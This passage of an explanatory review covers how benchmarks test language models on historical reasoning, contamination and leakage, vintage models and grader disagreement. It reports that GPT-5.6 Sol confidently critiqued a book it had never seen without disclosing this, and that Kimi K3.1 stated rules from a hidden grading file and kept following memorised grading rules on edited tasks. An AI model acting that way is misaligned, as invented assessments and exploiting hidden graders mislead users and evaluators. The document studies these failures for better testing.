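| Academic expression | 1,167 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Integrating viewpoints was the weakest skill for nearly every model. Most models met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for it, and GLM-4.6 did best, at 23%. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are bad at resolving conflicting historical records.

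Their own definition of the skill doesn't support that conclusion. A model earns these points by citing recent scholarship, presenting the mainstream academic view and connecting different scholars' arguments. One question asks what scholars have proposed about the examinations and the social changes between the Tang and Song dynasties. The rubric gives five points for mentioning the Japanese historian Naitō Konan, who argued that the system changed fundamentally in that period. A model can earn them by remembering his theory, without evaluating whether he was right or looking at any records from either dynasty.

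The evidence is also limited, because only 97 of the 10,891 criteria (0.9%) cover this skill, and a model that met 6% of them met only about six. Even at five points each, these criteria account for less than 2% of the marks on the first three tasks, so a model could improve greatly at this skill with little effect on its overall score.

There are more criteria for reasoning from evidence, but they have a similar limitation. They require a model to support its argument with concrete historical examples and reach a conclusion that scholars accept. Since the model receives no documents in the main test, it has to supply the evidence from memory. The question does not require it to decide whether a witness was lying.

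A comparison with historians suggests that the benchmark depends heavily on recall. About 20 history professors and doctoral students took part. Working from memory, they averaged 29.3, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 34.2 and Qwen3-235B 34.0 in the same comparison. Historians who could consult books averaged 60.7, about twice the score from memory. A model's low score from memory is therefore weak evidence that it reasons badly.

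Gao and colleagues also gave models extra material, but the comparison with the historians' books was hardly fair because a search program supplied passages from Chinese Wikipedia, which often lacked the specialised details the rubric required. Supplying more passages could also lower scores. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 27.4 with 10 retrieved documents to 25.5 with 100.

When Gao and colleagues instructed the models to cover who, what, when, where, why and how, and to list rival views where historians disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score doubled to 26.0. Kimi K2's rose from 22.8 to 36.1, but DeepSeek-R1's did not improve. Some of the original low scores must therefore have come from prompts that didn't specify how much detail the grading required.

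The imperial essays tested obedience to rules more than judgement. A Qing dynasty candidate could be disqualified for writing a character from an emperor's name, so the rubric deducts 60 points for this mistake. Qwen3-Max scored 87.1 on the essays, compared with 17.7 on the other three tasks.

The choice of questions matters most when testing models on historical disputes. Gao and colleagues discarded questions too contested for them to define stable criteria from their chosen sources. This made the grading more consistent but removed the questions that would have required the most judgement. Graders can sometimes keep such questions by writing criteria about the evidence instead of the verdict. For the Reichstag fire, for example, the criteria could cover the points that both camps accept.

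### A true account and a false one

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions for HistoricalMisinfo, the benchmark in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* For each event, they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one that a government or political movement had promoted. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, the factual account describes the contamination and the secrecy, while the revisionist one presents the disaster as at most a small industrial accident.

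The researchers then gave a model requests about each event in 11 settings, including a direct question, a textbook chapter, a newspaper article, a museum label, a social media post and a debate. They wrote a neutral version of each request and another that pushed for the revisionist account, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective or for help debunking the accepted account. Three model judges, which agreed reasonably well with human annotators, voted on whether each response was closer to the factual account.

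| Model (2023 to 2025) | Non-factual responses, neutral request (%) | Non-factual responses, revisionist request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

When requests were neutral, models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright. Most non-factual responses either softened the event or presented both accounts as equally valid. A softened response might call a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Social media posts, museum labels, speeches and debates produced the most failures, while fact checks and textbook chapters were among the formats that produced the fewest. This suggests that the same model may handle an event well in a careful analysis and badly in an 80-word label, so testers should not generalise from one format.

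The sharp rise in the second column is harder to interpret. It shows that these fairly small models will write propaganda when a user asks for it, which is a real risk, but not that they believe the propaganda or would misjudge the evidence. A lawyer who writes a speech for the minister in the invented murder case may privately think the minister is guilty. Testers could separate compliance from belief by asking the model afterwards, in a neutral tone, how probable each account is.

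A model may also fail because it lacks the relevant facts. When one model was asked to write a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, it invented a dam breach that killed hundreds. No Soviet official had claimed this, and the model had evidently not recalled the Kyshtym disaster. The rates by country fit this explanation. Responses about Guinea were non-factual 38.4% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Germany, whose crimes are much better documented in English. Each country contributed at least 50 events, so one or two odd questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

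Pairing a true account with a false one works for events such as the Holocaust, where the evidence is overwhelming and denial has no scholarly support. It would not work for events that historians still dispute, such as the Reichstag fire.

First, somebody has to decide which account is true. If the factual account held that van der Lubbe acted alone, the revisionist one would be that the Nazis set the fire. An answer that gave a probability of 0.6 to a lone arsonist and 0.3 to a few SA men would probably fail, because the judges' instructions require an answer to reject the false account and count it as an error to present the two as equally valid. That answer might still be a fair summary of the evidence. It would also have failed against a pair of accounts written in 1958, when the accepted account was that the Nazis were guilty.

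Second, with only two accounts to choose from, a judge would have to force a third, such as Hett's theory about a small SA group, into one of them.

Third, a true fact can support the "false" side. The detective Zirpins invented evidence against Communists, which makes his support for a single culprit less credible. An answer that included this could lose marks for moving towards the revisionist account, although the fact is relevant and well supported.

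The judges' instructions are also one-sided about numbers, penalising a response that gives fewer victims than the factual account but not one that gives more. That makes sense for catching people who play down atrocities, but on Katyn it would excuse a response that placed all 21,857 Polish deaths in the one forest or repeated the German announcement's exaggerated count of bodies there.

Finally, the false accounts come mostly from the states or movements that the factual accounts incriminate. A model could do well by rejecting whatever an accused government said, so this dataset, like a set of settled disputes, would need cases in which the accused was innocent.

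### Exam questions with documents

The Matura is the exam that Polish students take at the end of secondary school. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, August 2026) reports how eight models did on the history exams from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each exam has 36 to 39 short questions, nearly all with source material such as texts, maps, photographs or tables, followed by an essay. An experienced examiner checked the marks against the official guidelines.

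Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 96.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.2%. The students averaged 44.1%. All eight models, including GPT-4o from 2024, did at least as well as a student at the 94th percentile.

Despite the near-perfect totals, the results show a weakness in source criticism. In one question from the 2025 paper, candidates read fragments of three documents and must say which was created first, giving reasons drawn from the sources and their own knowledge. Most models could identify the documents but put them in the wrong order. Grok 4 and both Gemini models got full marks in all three runs, GPT-5.4 did so in one, and the other four models never did.

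Six of the eight models made a related mistake on a question in the 2024 paper. They worked out the order of events by comparing what the sources described, without considering who had written them and in what circumstances. Trzoss and colleagues call this "source decontextualization". The models treated the documents as statements of fact, but the examiners wanted them to treat each document as something people had made at a particular time. A reader who made this mistake with the Katyn file might date the killings to 1941 because Burdenko's report does, without asking who had controlled the graves before he arrived.

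Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top model overall, failed both of these questions in every run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered both correctly every time. Most short questions are worth one or two points in a 60-point paper, so a model can repeatedly fail at source criticism and lose only a few per cent. A school choosing a model to help students with sources would learn more from these two questions than from the 0.4-point difference between the two models' totals.

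Two questions are too few to rank models, and the mistakes may partly reflect gaps in knowledge. A model that lacks information about when a Polish political group was active cannot date its manifesto, however careful its reasoning about authorship. Models also did poorly on questions about communist Poland that had no such problem with sources, often naming the right people but placing them in the wrong period.

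The essays' marks hardly depended on which side they argued. On topics where the examiners expected candidates to argue against a thesis, GPT-5.4 agreed with it in two thirds of the runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 argued against it in 77.8%. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, and those that took the right one averaged 14.69. The marking scheme evidently gives credit for structure, facts and fluency even when the essay argues for the wrong conclusion. A rubric for historical disputes would need criteria that link the conclusion to the evidence, or a well-written defence of the wrong verdict could get nearly full marks.

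The Digital Inquiry Group's *Slave Quarters*, a test for school students, isolates the skill with a single question. Students consider a photograph of enslaved people's former homes in the United States, taken decades after slavery ended. Good answers explain both what the photograph reveals about living conditions and why its late date limits its value. The test was not designed for AI, but a version with an unfamiliar document would work well for testing models, because knowing other historians' verdicts would not help much.

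### Is historical reasoning beyond current models?

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five benchmarks. Hutchinson argues that models recognise patterns well, but that their performance collapses when researchers remove questions the models may have seen in training, when the subject moves from Western to global history, and when models have to write answers instead of choosing them.

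These patterns are a plausible reason to be wary of easy tests, but they do not establish that AI models cannot reason about history, partly because different kinds of question are scored on different scales. Someone who knows nothing gets about 25% on a test with four choices and close to zero on a detailed rubric. Low rubric scores can also be misleading, since trained historians working from memory scored only 29 on ProHist-Bench. A score could fall from 53% on multiple-choice questions to 28% on that benchmark's rubric without any difference in reasoning.

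Newer results also contradict two of the three patterns. Models scored above 95% on the Matura, even though it consists largely of written answers. Most models did worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points, but the gap was negligible for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The remaining pattern is harder to dismiss, because the exam papers and official answers are online and models may have seen them in training.

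Hutchinson submitted the paper in November 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then and have done well on tasks close to source criticism. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered both difficult source questions on the Matura correctly in every run. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with invented reports, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record. These results show that models can do at least some reasoning about sources.

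These results do not show that models can judge sources reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, failed the same two Matura questions, and GPT-6 Sol gave almost no weight to whether sources were independent in one part of Zhang and colleagues' test. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Hutchinson's, that some recent models judge sources well in short, clearly stated problems. The history benchmarks have not tested whether they can do so with a long, contradictory file.

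### The test that is still missing

As of 5 December 2026, none of the history benchmarks described here gives a model a full dossier on a disputed event and scores how well its stated confidence fits the evidence.

| Benchmark | Supplies source material | Uses disputed events | Gives marks for judging sources | Scores stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiST-LLM | No | No | No | No |
| HistBench | Often | Rarely | Rarely | No |
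| ProHist-Bench | No | Discards the most contested | Rarely | No |
| HistoricalMisinfo | No | Yes, with one account marked as true | No | No |
| Matura | Yes | In some essays | In a few questions | No |

Researchers could combine the Matura's format of documents and short source questions with the detailed criteria from ProHist-Bench and the varied settings from HistoricalMisinfo. For settled disputes such as Katyn, they could also ask the model for a probability and grade it with a Brier score.

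Live disputes need a different approach, such as one used by a benchmark from outside history. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created LMCA to test how well models evaluate arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and Epoch AI reports results for it. People in these fields often disagree about the right conclusion but can still recognise a bad argument. The benchmark has 560 texts that defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings. A model rates the same arguments, and its score depends on how closely its ratings correlate with the experts'.

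Historians could build the same kind of test around the Reichstag fire. One argument might be that Goebbels's diary mentions no plot, so no Nazi was involved. Another might be that the missing traces of petroleum prove little, because petroleum would have burned away. Historians should rate the second argument well above the first, whoever they think lit the fire. More than half of the arguments in LMCA have only one expert rating, but a historical version would need several for each argument, from historians on both sides of the dispute, to show whether they agree.

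## Whether the model reads the evidence or remembers the verdict

A model that does well on the Polish exams or on a dossier about Katyn may be either judging the sources or recalling the answer. Testers need to know which, but the usual ways of finding out are less reliable than they seem.

### Three leaks

An item leak is contamination with the test question itself, usually together with its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) by giving them some solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same tests word for word, with the right answers. It reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems, including a typo in one of them. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered its average score over 20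 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four models to last. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

A verdict can leak even if the test question never appeared in the model's training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that the events that settle a question also produce articles about it, and a model that trains on those articles learns the outcome. A tester could compile a new dossier on Katyn with no sources after February 1944, but the model would still have trained on thousands of later texts that name the Soviet secret police as the killers.

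In an argument leak, the model has read the historians' published reasoning. It can answer a question about the Reichstag fire by repeating Hett's argument about how fast the chamber burned, without working anything out from the times in the dossier. This earns it points on a rubric meant to measure reasoning, whereas a verdict leak mainly improves its Brier score. Argument leaks also affect disputes that have no agreed verdict to remember.

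All three leaks affect famous disputes. Teachers set exam questions on them, reference books state the outcome, and historians publish long arguments that quote the main documents. A new dossier removes only the item leak. Testers can catch some argument leaks by leaving out a document that historians often cite. If the Reichstag dossier omits Brüning's letter about an accelerant and the answer mentions the letter, the model must have remembered it. This check would miss a remembered argument that uses only documents in the dossier.

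### Measuring what a model remembers

Economists have the same problem when they use a model to forecast from old documents. A model that reads a 2021 statement from the US central bank may have already learned from its training data that inflation rose in 2022. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured this kind of memory by withholding the documents, so that models could only remember or guess. They gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the US economy had grown at an annual rate above 2%.

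To test how well guessing works, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models whose training text ends on 31 December of successive years. For each quarter, they chose a version whose training text ended before the growth figure came out. The score is the probability that a model rates a random high-growth quarter as more likely to be high-growth than a random low-growth quarter, so coin flips would score 0.5.

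| Model | Score from the date alone |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, always a version too old to know the answer | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, training ended in 2011 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 |

The 2011 version could have learned 47 of the 100 answers in training, but it scored about 0.6 even on the later quarters. It had evidently learned associations with dates and eras that happened to fit. A score of 0.6 is therefore not evidence of memory, although it is better than chance. Six of the seven modern models scored clearly higher than the versions that could not have learned the answers. These modern models are small and were released in 2024, and current models have probably memorised far more, especially about events as famous as the Reichstag fire.

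Arunkumar and colleagues could not show that this memory improved actual forecasts. Access to later text changed the accuracy of growth forecasts by between −0.9% and +3.4%, but the test covered so few quarters that it could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% or more. A benchmark of a few dozen historical disputes would have the same weakness. Testers would do better to measure memory directly, by naming each dispute to the model without any documents and asking it how probable each explanation is.

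Another common method is a membership score, which uses how predictable a text's words are to the model to estimate whether the text was in the training data. In this study, the scores mostly sorted documents by period and type. OLMo-2's developers have published its training text, so Arunkumar and colleagues could search it instead. They found matching passages for 68% of the central-bank documents released up to 2021 and for none released from 2023 on. The last match was from 2 November 2022, a year before the developers' stated cutoff. A published cutoff can evidently be a year too late for a particular kind of document.

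### Why a fall after the cutoff proves little

Researchers often compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, and treat lower scores on the later material as a sign of contamination. This comparison can miss contamination or suggest it where there is none.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) showed how a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff can disappear. The researchers had o4-mini write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers and gave them to eight models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in, all three did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Rewording a set of programming problems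 also removed a well-known post-cutoff drop, even though the solutions stayed the same.

To find the reason, they tested OLMo2-7B on 40 papers known to be in its training data, using a technique that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The technique ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reworded ones. Since all the papers were in the training data, a steady score doesn't prove that the test material was absent from training. Rewording probably does less to hide a famous verdict, because a model has been trained on many phrasings of "the Soviets shot the prisoners at Katyn".

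It is just as easy to see leakage where there is none. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on forecasting questions that were all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie proved that this effect can't be separated from skill or leakage using scores alone, however many questions a test contains.

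The researchers got around this problem by deliberately leaking the outcomes to one model. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04. With 64 documents per question, the most tested, the improvement was thirteen times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth.

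A simple formula explains why a little memory goes a long way. Let *p* be the probability a model would give honestly, *y* the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* the strength of its memory, from 0 to 1. If memory pulls the answer towards the outcome, the model states:

(1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*

A memory with weight *w* multiplies the error by 1 − *w*, and so multiplies the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². Suppose an honest reader of the 1944 dossier would give Soviet guilt a probability of 0.6, for a Brier score of 0.16. A half-strength memory raises the answer to 0.8 and cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.04. An answer of 0.8 looks like careful judgement, so a grader would have no reason to suspect it. Memory helps most when the outcome surprised people at the time, so a model with some memory of the verdict has a large advantage on Katyn, where the propagandist was right.

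Leaks of this kind can be measured in commercial models if there is a leak-free baseline for comparison. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers with forecasts that related models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage. They found no significant leakage in five other models that had looked suspicious on the simple before-and-after check, although they could have missed smaller leaks.

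### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to answer as if it were February 1944. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* On the hardest questions, whose answers depended indirectly on an event the model was supposed not to know about, GPT-4o gave the answer that fitted the earlier date 50.5% of the time. Asking it to think step by step cut this to 25.1%, perhaps because reasoning brought up the later facts. The figure was 66.4% when the model first had to restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, but the drop in GPT-4o's score is a serious concern for a test that asks models to reason at length.

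Asai and colleagues also collected 900 events from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century whose dates the model had learned. They set a cutoff up to nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered no 72% of the time with the plain instruction and about 90% of the time with both extra steps.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can pretend not to know the outcome. It could deny having heard of the Soviet admission while the admission still influenced its estimate. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models and 470 forecasting questions, comparing pretended ignorance of outcomes from before the models' real cutoff with true ignorance of later ones. Arunkumar and colleagues report that a 52% gap remained between the two. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth liken a model feigning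 ignorance to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

### Remedies and their costs

Other remedies change the material or the way testers use it. Most of them deal with only some of the leaks.

| Remedy | Item leak | Verdict leak | Argument leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised names | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Altered facts | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes some of it |
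| Invented dossiers | Prevents it until publication | Prevents it | Mostly prevents it |
| Undigitised archives | Prevents it until publication | Usually prevents it | Usually prevents it |
| Newly released records | Prevents it at first | Partly | Rarely |
| Private test sets | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Closed-book baseline | Estimates it | Estimates it | Hardly detects it |

Anonymising a dossier by replacing "Reichstag" with "the parliament" won't hide the event if the dossier still says that the building burned down four weeks after a new chancellor took office. Removing more detail also removes evidence. Valla could not have noticed the satraps in the Donation of Constantine if somebody had changed the official titles first. A change in score after anonymising is also hard to interpret. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which removing company names from headlines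 improved a GPT model's trading results even in the period covered by its training data, so names can distract a model as well as trigger recall. Testers can ask the model afterwards which event the dossier describes and discard its verdict if it answers correctly, but a model might not report a case it recognises.

Testers can change the evidence so that it supports a different verdict. In an altered Katyn dossier, the prisoners' letters home might continue until June 1941, with neutral postmarks. German guilt would then be much more probable, and a model that still gave Soviet guilt a probability of 0.95 would probably be remembering the verdict. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports similar behavior on programming tasks. When researchers edited a task to contradict one of its usual grading rules, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

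Testers who alter a historical case have to make every document fit the change, or a careful reader will notice the contradiction. Even then, a model that sticks to the historical verdict may be reasoning well, because a model that knows about Katyn has good reason to suspect that letters from 1941 are forgeries. Testers therefore have to say at the start that the case is fictional, which loses some of the realism they wanted from a true story.

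Invented dossiers give testers full control, as the experiments with invented sources showed, but they are tidier than a real archive. An author who borrows the plot of a famous case may also copy its verdict. Once published, an invented dossier can leak into training data like any other test.

Real papers in **undigitised archives** avoid all three leaks if nobody has written about them. But somebody has to travel to the archive, transcribe the papers and get permission to use them. Few historians will know the case well enough to grade the answers, and there may be no later discovery that settles who was right.

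If an archive opens after a model's training cutoff, the new files can settle a dispute that the model knows only from older evidence. But people have often guessed the answer before the records open, as O'Malley did about Katyn in 1943, so the training data may already include the right verdict and the arguments for it. A recently published text may not be new to the model either. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on newly published text, warns that stated cutoffs may be incomplete and that copies may have circulated earlier. The risk grows as the material ages, so testers have to keep replacing it, which is difficult because they don't control when archives open.

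Keeping a test set private stops the questions from leaking, but the model may still have learned the verdicts and arguments from history books. Outsiders also can't check whether the questions are fair, and testers who send them to a company's model have to trust the company not to train on them. A file that a model can't open during a test isn't necessarily private either. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the permitted range of all four voices, which appeared only in the task's hidden grading file. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model stated such hidden rules while working on 14.3% of 63 tasks, compared with 1.6% for the earlier Kimi K3.

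### Subtracting the closed-book score

Testers can still use famous disputes if they measure how much a model already knew. They ask each question first without the dossier and then with it, and credit the model only with the improvement. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) did this for forecasting questions. Six models averaged 58.7% from memory and 68.8% when they could search articles from before a set date, an improvement of about 10 percentage points.

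Without any articles, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all the questions right. After Chi and colleagues removed the questions that opened before its cutoff, it got only 52.7% of the rest right. The remaining questions may also have been harder, which would explain some of the drop.

The following Brier scores for two models on 40 settled disputes are invented. For the second row, the models were given stripped dossiers that contain the names, dates and places but none of the evidence.

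| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Stripped dossier | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Full dossier | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Improvement over the question only | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Improvement over the stripped dossier | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Share of the stripped-dossier score removed by the evidence | 40% | 40% |

Model A had the higher open-book score, but Model B gained nearly three times as much over its question-only score. Almost half of B's gain came from the names and dates, which triggered recall of cases that the question alone had not. A tester who used only the question as a baseline would have wrongly attributed that part of the gain to B's use of the evidence.

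The remaining difference, 0.06 against 0.04, is also misleading. If a reader with no memory of a case moves from 0.5 to 0.8 on a true claim after reading the dossier, the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.04, an improvement of 0.21. If the same reader has a half-strength memory of the verdict, the formula above gives answers of 0.75 before reading and 0.90 after. The score then falls from 0.0625 to 0.01, an improvement of only 0.0525. The reader used the dossier equally well both times, but the second improvement is a quarter the size of the first. The *share* of the score removed is 84% in both cases, so it is the fairer measure. By that measure, models A and B are equally good.

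This works only if memory is equally strong with and without the evidence, and the share means little when the baseline is already close to zero. Testers could sensibly drop any dispute that a model gets almost perfectly right from the stripped dossier. A baseline also counts legitimate background knowledge as memory. Knowing how the Soviet secret police usually worked is part of judging the Katyn documents, and historians would call it contextualisation. Subtracting rubric points also does little to correct for argument leaks. A model may remember a historian's argument but not mention it until the dossier supplies the document that the argument rests on, and the points would then count as an improvement from reading.

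### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model is trained only on text from before a cutoff date, so it can't remember a verdict reached later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens, almost all from a collection of books at Harvard. Göttlich's team in Zurich built the Ranke-4B models, which learned from 80 billion tokens and have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The model with the 1946 cutoff could have read the wartime claims about Katyn but not the later Soviet admission.

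Teaching a model trained only on old text to answer questions can introduce modern influences, because the usual training examples are modern. Levine and colleagues took their examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias. But they then trained Talkie using Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of its answers, and an earlier version wrote in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule, under which example answers could use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

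Old text also contains material newer than its date, such as a later introduction or a library's catalogue note. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM's developers traced its information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a periodical that the library had filed under the year it began. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a first attempt at a Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff. The sorting rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty and let his collected works through.

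Developers look for such leaks in three ways. One is to measure a model's surprise at descriptions of dated events, which should rise for events after the cutoff, as it does for TypewriterLM and Talkie. Another is to ask about later events. TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for at most 0.1% of 1,168 events after its cutoff. This is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because even its best version managed only 6.2% of the earlier events it was supposed to recall, and a model that recalls so little would seldom reveal a leak. The third way is to search the training text itself. Liu searched the repaired Chinese collection using names and dates that the cleaning rules had not covered, and still found at least four late books and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model had exposed them.

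Vintage models can't stand in for current ones, mainly because they are less capable. On easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%, against 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. Part of the gap comes from training on scanned text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. TypewriterLM can also take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, about 6,000 words, which is too little for most dossiers.

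If Talkie judged a dossier badly, the cause could be its lack of hindsight or its lack of ability, and either way the result would be weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra. Using Talkie as the clean comparison for a modern model is also risky. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched comparison model with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, their estimate of leakage rose to 0.055, although the estimate with the well-matched model had not been significant. Talkie's developers provide a better comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing but trained on web text. If both models read a dossier on a dispute from the 1930s, the twin's advantage would give a rough upper limit on how much hindsight helps a model of that size.

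Vintage models are also poor at detecting when a question falls outside their training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a Polish model trained on text from before 1918. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that had killed a crown prince.

### The Doctor Fry test

A much stronger model made a similar mistake in August 2026. A tester searched a second-hand bookshop for a book that no AI model would have been trained on, and bought *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a headmaster of Berkhamsted School. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, and the tester could find no digital version. The tester told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that they were reading the book and had just finished the chapter on Fry's time at Durham, then asked for its opinion of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing.

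GPT-5.6 Sol called the description "slightly generous" because it had found online that Fry played in the Durham School team in 1869 and 1870 and that Winterbottom had come to admire him. According to the tester, these comments bore no relation to what Winterbottom wrote. The model gave similar answers at every reasoning setting and never mentioned that it had not seen the book. When the tester also asked for epistemic humility and no unsubstantiated claims, it admitted the problem at only one setting and mostly softened its wording at the others.

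The answer reads like source criticism because it names the author's motive, identifies the statement the motive affects and compares that statement with an independent record. It could earn most of the points on a rubric for judging interested testimony, even though the model had no testimony to judge, and a grader without a copy of the book would have had trouble noticing. Obscure sources are useful because a model asked about a famous biography might remember enough reviews to be right by luck. But an obscure book can have a well-documented subject. GPT-5.6 Sol and other models answered questions about Fry's life remarkably well from scattered web pages, so the tester had to ask about Winterbottom's text instead.

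One prompt about one passage can't show how often this happens. The prompt was worded as if the model could discuss the book, and a model that tends to go along with users might have behaved differently if asked first whether it had access. The tester was the only grader. He or she has kept the passage private so that it can be used to test future models, so anyone checking the verdict has to find a copy. The result doesn't show whether the model failed to notice the gap or noticed and concealed it. OpenAI has since released newer models.

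A larger version could use many such books and ask about each passage under four conditions: with the right chapter, with a different chapter, with no chapter, and with the title of a book that does not exist. A model that reads the evidence should assess the description only in the first condition and say what is missing in the others. Dossiers on historical disputes could include the same check, for example by listing the subordinate's first statement to the police in the contents but leaving out the document. A model that then comments on the statement's tone has invented a source.

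## Grading answers when experts disagree

One tester graded the answers about *Doctor Fry* alone, so no other grader could dispute the marks. Disagreement is normal when several people grade. Suppose a model writes that the order missing from the minister's files may have burned with everything else, so its absence proves little. The rubric offers two points for explaining why the order's absence is weak evidence. One historian gives both and another none.

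### Three causes of disagreement

The second historian may have carelessly skipped the sentence after hours of marking, which a second reading would correct. Or the two historians may have understood the rubric differently, because it doesn't say whether mentioning the fire is enough or whether the answer must also ask if the ministry ever put such orders on paper. The rubric's author can clarify that criterion with one more sentence. Or both historians may have read the answer carefully and understood the criterion, but disagree about the evidence, because the second has worked on this ministry's records and believes that its clerks sent copies of every order to the provinces, where the fire couldn't have destroyed them.

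When graders give the same answer different marks, testers should fix any carelessness or unclear criteria behind the difference, because both add errors to the scores. They should record real disagreements, which show that the evidence doesn't settle the point. To check for carelessness, they can give a grader the same answer twice without saying so and compare the marks. To check for unclear criteria, they can ask each grader to write down what the criterion requires. If two graders agree about that, reread the answer and still give different marks, the disagreement is probably real, and their reasons will show where it lies.

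If graders set the answer key by majority vote and three out of five historians accept an argument, the key records only "yes", and a model that agrees with the other two gets no points. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can erase important differences between graders, and treats disagreement between experts as something to study.

A dossier can also cause disagreement by leaving out facts that its compiler could have supplied. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why doctors disagree when grading AI answers to medical questions. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked information that somebody could have obtained, while genuine ambiguity had no effect. If historians resemble doctors in this, a note on how the ministry filed its orders would prevent some disagreements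 between graders, but not most, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### What clearer criteria can fix

A rubric that lists criteria without ranking them may not determine which of two answers is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of two travel plans, one with two options and their costs, the other with a single concise recommendation. The first plan wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, yet both sets fit the rubric. When six open-weight models judged 1,345 such conflicts without step-by-step reasoning, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of them, depending on the model.

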